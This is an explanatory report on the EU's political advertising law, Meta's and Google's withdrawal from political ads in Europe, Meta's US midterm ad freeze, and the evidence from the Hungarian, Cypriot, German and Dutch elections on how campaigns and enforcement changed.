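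Meta followed in July 2025. Sours (2025) told developers in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* that Meta would stop delivering such ads in the EU at 6 p.m. Central European Time on 6 October. Politicians can still post for free. Sifaoui tracked changes to other platforms' terms and found that they had tightened their rules without announcing it, in some cases beyond the EU.

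### Does the law force platforms to leave?

Meta objected mainly to the limits on personal data. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, it argued that these limits would make ads less relevant, and that redesigning its product would not guarantee regulators' approval. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, gives a more specific explanation in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*. It thinks Meta can't promise that its ad system never uses sensitive data. Meta would therefore need a separate system for political ads, and a clear line between political and other ads that nobody knows how to draw.

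The European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025) presents the TTPA as a transparency measure, and the law doesn't ban political ads. According to SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, Meta could have adapted its systems, and its withdrawal appears to go further than the law requires. Meta chose to withdraw, though it may well be right that complying would have been difficult. Political ads bring it little revenue, so it lost little money by withdrawing.

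### The freeze before the US midterms

In the United States, Meta still sells political ads but blocks new ones just before elections, as it has in every cycle since 2020. The midterm freeze, which Meta (2026) announced in February, is scheduled from 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 27 October 2026 to 11:59 p.m. on election day, 3 November. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day*, the rationale is that there isn't enough time to contest new claims so close to a vote.

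Any ad that had appeared at least once before the freeze could keep running. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*, quotes the full list of permitted changes. Advertisers could adjust an ad's bid, budget and end date, and could pause or restart it, but they couldn't change its content, placement, targeting or optimisation. Meta's systems can take 6 to 24 hours to record an impression, so an ad launched on the last day might have to wait before it could run again.

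These terms limit new messages, not spending. They allow a campaign to prepare an attack ad, run it for a single impression (about 2.5 cents at the 2020 price), pause it, and release it with a large budget on the final weekend. The opponent couldn't answer with a new ad on Facebook or Instagram. The freeze stops campaigns from advertising false claims about events in the last week, but it also stops them from advertising corrections.

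### Political ads that still ran in the EU

Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 was the first major test of the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising in the EU. The research institute Political Capital monitored 407 politicians and groups and found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in the first six weeks of the year, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that actors linked to the governing party, Fidesz, were behind 456 of them.

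Meta's filters caught few of these ads at first. In January, 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 ads, and 162 of them got through. The most active candidate, Zita Kelei, placed 39, and 31 reached users, according to Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026).

Researchers in Cyprus searched three platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates in the parliamentary election of May 2026. Carolan reports what they found:

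| Platform | Political ads found | How the platform enforced its ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Removed less than 1% while they were running |
| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | Removed one in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | Verified advertisers' identities |

Meta asked advertisers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the advertiser was a candidate. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google's identity checks probably explain much of its lower count, although a search by name misses ads that don't name anyone.

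The platforms were able to remove many more ads once someone pointed them out. Within 30 hours of a meeting between Meta and the researchers, 687 takedown notices appeared, 172 times the previous record for a single day. TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of a similar meeting. The project took two people about a month each, so companies of this size can't reasonably blame a lack of resources.

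Removing individual ads also does little against a determined advertiser. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) follows a Hungarian Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), which ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta classified every ad as political. In 96 percent of the observed cases, the page's operators republished the same content on the day the previous ad ended or the day after. Google's identity checks did not stop such ads either. Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that closely resembled ones Meta had removed, and Google removed none.

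Even so, most political ads disappeared. Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on Meta and Google ads in the first nine months of 2025, about €1 million a month, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). The National Resistance Movement spent at least €148,000 by mid-February 2026, around 3 percent of what the whole Fidesz side would have spent in that time at the earlier rate. Other proxies also bought ads, including a page with a few hundred followers that ran 380, so total spending was higher, but probably still far below the earlier level.

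Even less political advertising seems to have got past the ban in Germany. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), a few hundred ads that mentioned the main parties ran before the September 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, but they reached few people and few came from official campaigns. In Ireland, politicians' ads were still running on Meta that month, as The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports.

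### Where the money and effort went

German parties moved some of their money offline. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026), the journalist Ingo Dachwitz asked campaigners in three states how they had adapted. The Christian Democrats in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern put money into better content, their own digital infrastructure and regional media. The Left in Saxony-Anhalt spent much more on events. According to the campaign analyst Martin Fuchs, parties there also put up 40,000 more posters than at the previous election, only partly because new parties were running.

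Few of the campaigners thought that political communication had got worse, but several missed being able to limit ads to their own constituency, and some said that ads had helped them reach people outside their usual audience. Dachwitz did not ask the far-right AfD, and these are the impressions of six campaigns that chose to reply, without budgets to check them against.

Dutch campaigns had to report more about their advertising before the October 2025 election, but the records are incomplete. Of 65 campaigns covered by AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), only 43 reported which media they had used. The biggest campaign, which was by the centrist party D66 and cost €2.4 million, did not report this. The records therefore don't show how much of the money went to television, websites or influencers.

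AlgoSoc predicted a shift to influencers, and Krekó and Molnár describe pro-government investment in loyal influencers in Hungary. But without a record of payments before and after the ban, no one can measure how much money moved. AlgoSoc also predicted that parties were unlikely to campaign more in the streets, but German campaigns have shown new interest in events and posters.

Fidesz tried hardest to replace paid reach with organic reach. Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, launched an online group called Fight Club, whose roughly 60,000 members were told which posts to like, share and comment on. The party also set up closed Facebook groups for local supporters and published many short videos, which Facebook's algorithm favours. Journalists at the news site Telex separately uncovered about 2,000 fake pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts.

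Political Capital judged that the supporter groups had only a modest effect and that ads had given Fidesz much broader reach. Opposition Tisza candidates had fewer followers than Fidesz candidates, but their posts got twice as many reactions. Evidently, a large organisation can't easily make people want to share its posts, even if it can produce more of them.

### Small parties, charities and newsrooms

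Small parties have fewer ways to replace a targeted ad. Bloomberg Government's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) describes how Denk, a Dutch party that mainly represents minorities, used to aim Facebook ads at people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Its head of communications said Meta had created a level playing field that had now "completely disappeared". Denk still kept its three seats in parliament that month, so losing the ads did not obviously reduce its representation.

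Local candidates may have lost more than national parties. Who Targets Me points out that a council candidate could once reach the right voters with a few hundred euros' worth of ads, whereas the ranking algorithm may show a free post to people at the other end of the country. Local candidates may not be able to afford the television time or posters that a national party can buy instead. The policy expert quoted by Pulse-Z also expects small parties and grassroots groups to suffer most.

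Meta's ban affects charities because it covers social issues. European charities spend millions of euros a year on ads to find donors, and Who Targets Me warned in 2025 that they couldn't replace the lost income in time. That was a forecast, and measuring the actual losses would require the charities' accounts. There is firmer evidence that the ban affected organisations that weren't campaigning for anything. In October 2025, newsrooms across Europe found that Meta had removed some of their ads, according to CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025).

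### Who benefits?

Supporters of a ban hope it will weaken rich parties and spare voters from manipulation. Critics expect it to help politicians who already have large followings or who post provocative content that algorithms spread for free.

Hungary's experience partly supports both views. Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87 percent of political ad spending on Meta and Google, so they had the most to lose. Who Targets Me still expected Orbán to benefit, because algorithms and paid influencers would promote his message while the opposition could no longer buy ads to answer it. But the opposition party Tisza won the election. Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney (2026) reports that journalists at the fact-checking site Lakmusz consider the shutdown a net benefit because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. Voters still saw many deepfakes, some in ads that got past the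 ban.

The missing ads probably didn't decide the election. At its earlier rate, the Fidesz side would have spent about €6 million in the six months before the vote. The best US estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000. If a euro is treated as a dollar, that gives about 85,000 net votes, or 1.4 points of the margin if 6 million people vote. Doubling the spending and using the upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 raises this to about 6 points, still less than Fidesz's deficit of more than 10 points in the polls. This is only a rough check, because Hungarian ad prices and voters differ from American ones.

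Who Targets Me argues that the AfD gained most from the ban in Germany. Political advertisers there spent around €14 million on online ads in three months before the February 2025 federal election. The AfD spent 2.75 percent of that. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about five times as much, so the ban removed more of these parties' advertising than of the AfD's.

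But spending exaggerates the difference in what the parties lost. In the 2021 German election, the AfD got more than five times as many impressions per euro as the Greens. If that was still true in 2025, the AfD got over half as many paid impressions as the Greens for a tenth of the money. The votes at stake also look few. The Greens outspent the AfD by about €3.5 million. At 14 net votes per $1,000, that would yield roughly 50,000 net votes out of almost 50 million cast.

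The critics also argue that without ads, nothing competes with whatever the algorithm favours. AlgoSoc gives the example of a Dutch far-right meme page, secretly run by two members of parliament, that got more engagement than any national politician's page. This is good evidence that provocative content can thrive without payment, but it is of little use for judging the ban, which began only three weeks before the Dutch election. The Hungarian result also shows that the side with the most extreme message doesn't always get the most organic reach.

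How much manipulation voters have escaped depends on how the ads were used. In AlgoSoc's research on 113 elections around the world, the median share of an election's ad budget that went to ads with three or more targeting criteria was 7 percent. Most ads used a single criterion, usually location, so the elaborate microtargeting that worries many people was a small part of what disappeared. Removing political ads from Americans' feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarization or trust in elections. Hungarians may have been spared more manipulation, because one side had bought most of the ads and used many of them to spread disinformation.

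### The limits of before-and-after comparisons

Comparing Hungarian politics before and after October 2025 would overstate the ban's effect, because Tisza was already ahead. The party that dominated advertising did lose power six months after it lost its ads. But DW reported that before the ban, Tisza led the polls and its leader, Péter Magyar, had the highest organic reach on Facebook every month. Magyar had never bought a political ad. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD was also leading polls before the ads disappeared.

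Fidesz reorganised its supporters and started producing more videos because of the ban, so the election result reflected both the ban and the party's response. Meta had also changed the amount of political content in its feeds several times between 2021 and 2025. If a politician's organic reach rose after October 2025, the cause could be the lack of ads, a change in ranking or an approaching election.

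Political ads also became harder to count. Google deleted seven years of European political ad records when it withdrew, which removed much of the baseline. Before the ban, researchers could count the ads that advertisers had declared as political. Now they have to search for undeclared ones, so part of any apparent fall in numbers may come from ads they failed to find.

The ban applies only in the EU, so a study of countries with and without it would be more reliable than a study of one country's election. Researchers could compare candidates who had relied heavily on ads with candidates who hadn't, both in EU countries and in places such as the United Kingdom, where Meta still sells political ads. If the heavy advertisers lost votes relative to their rivals only in the EU, the ban would be a likely cause.
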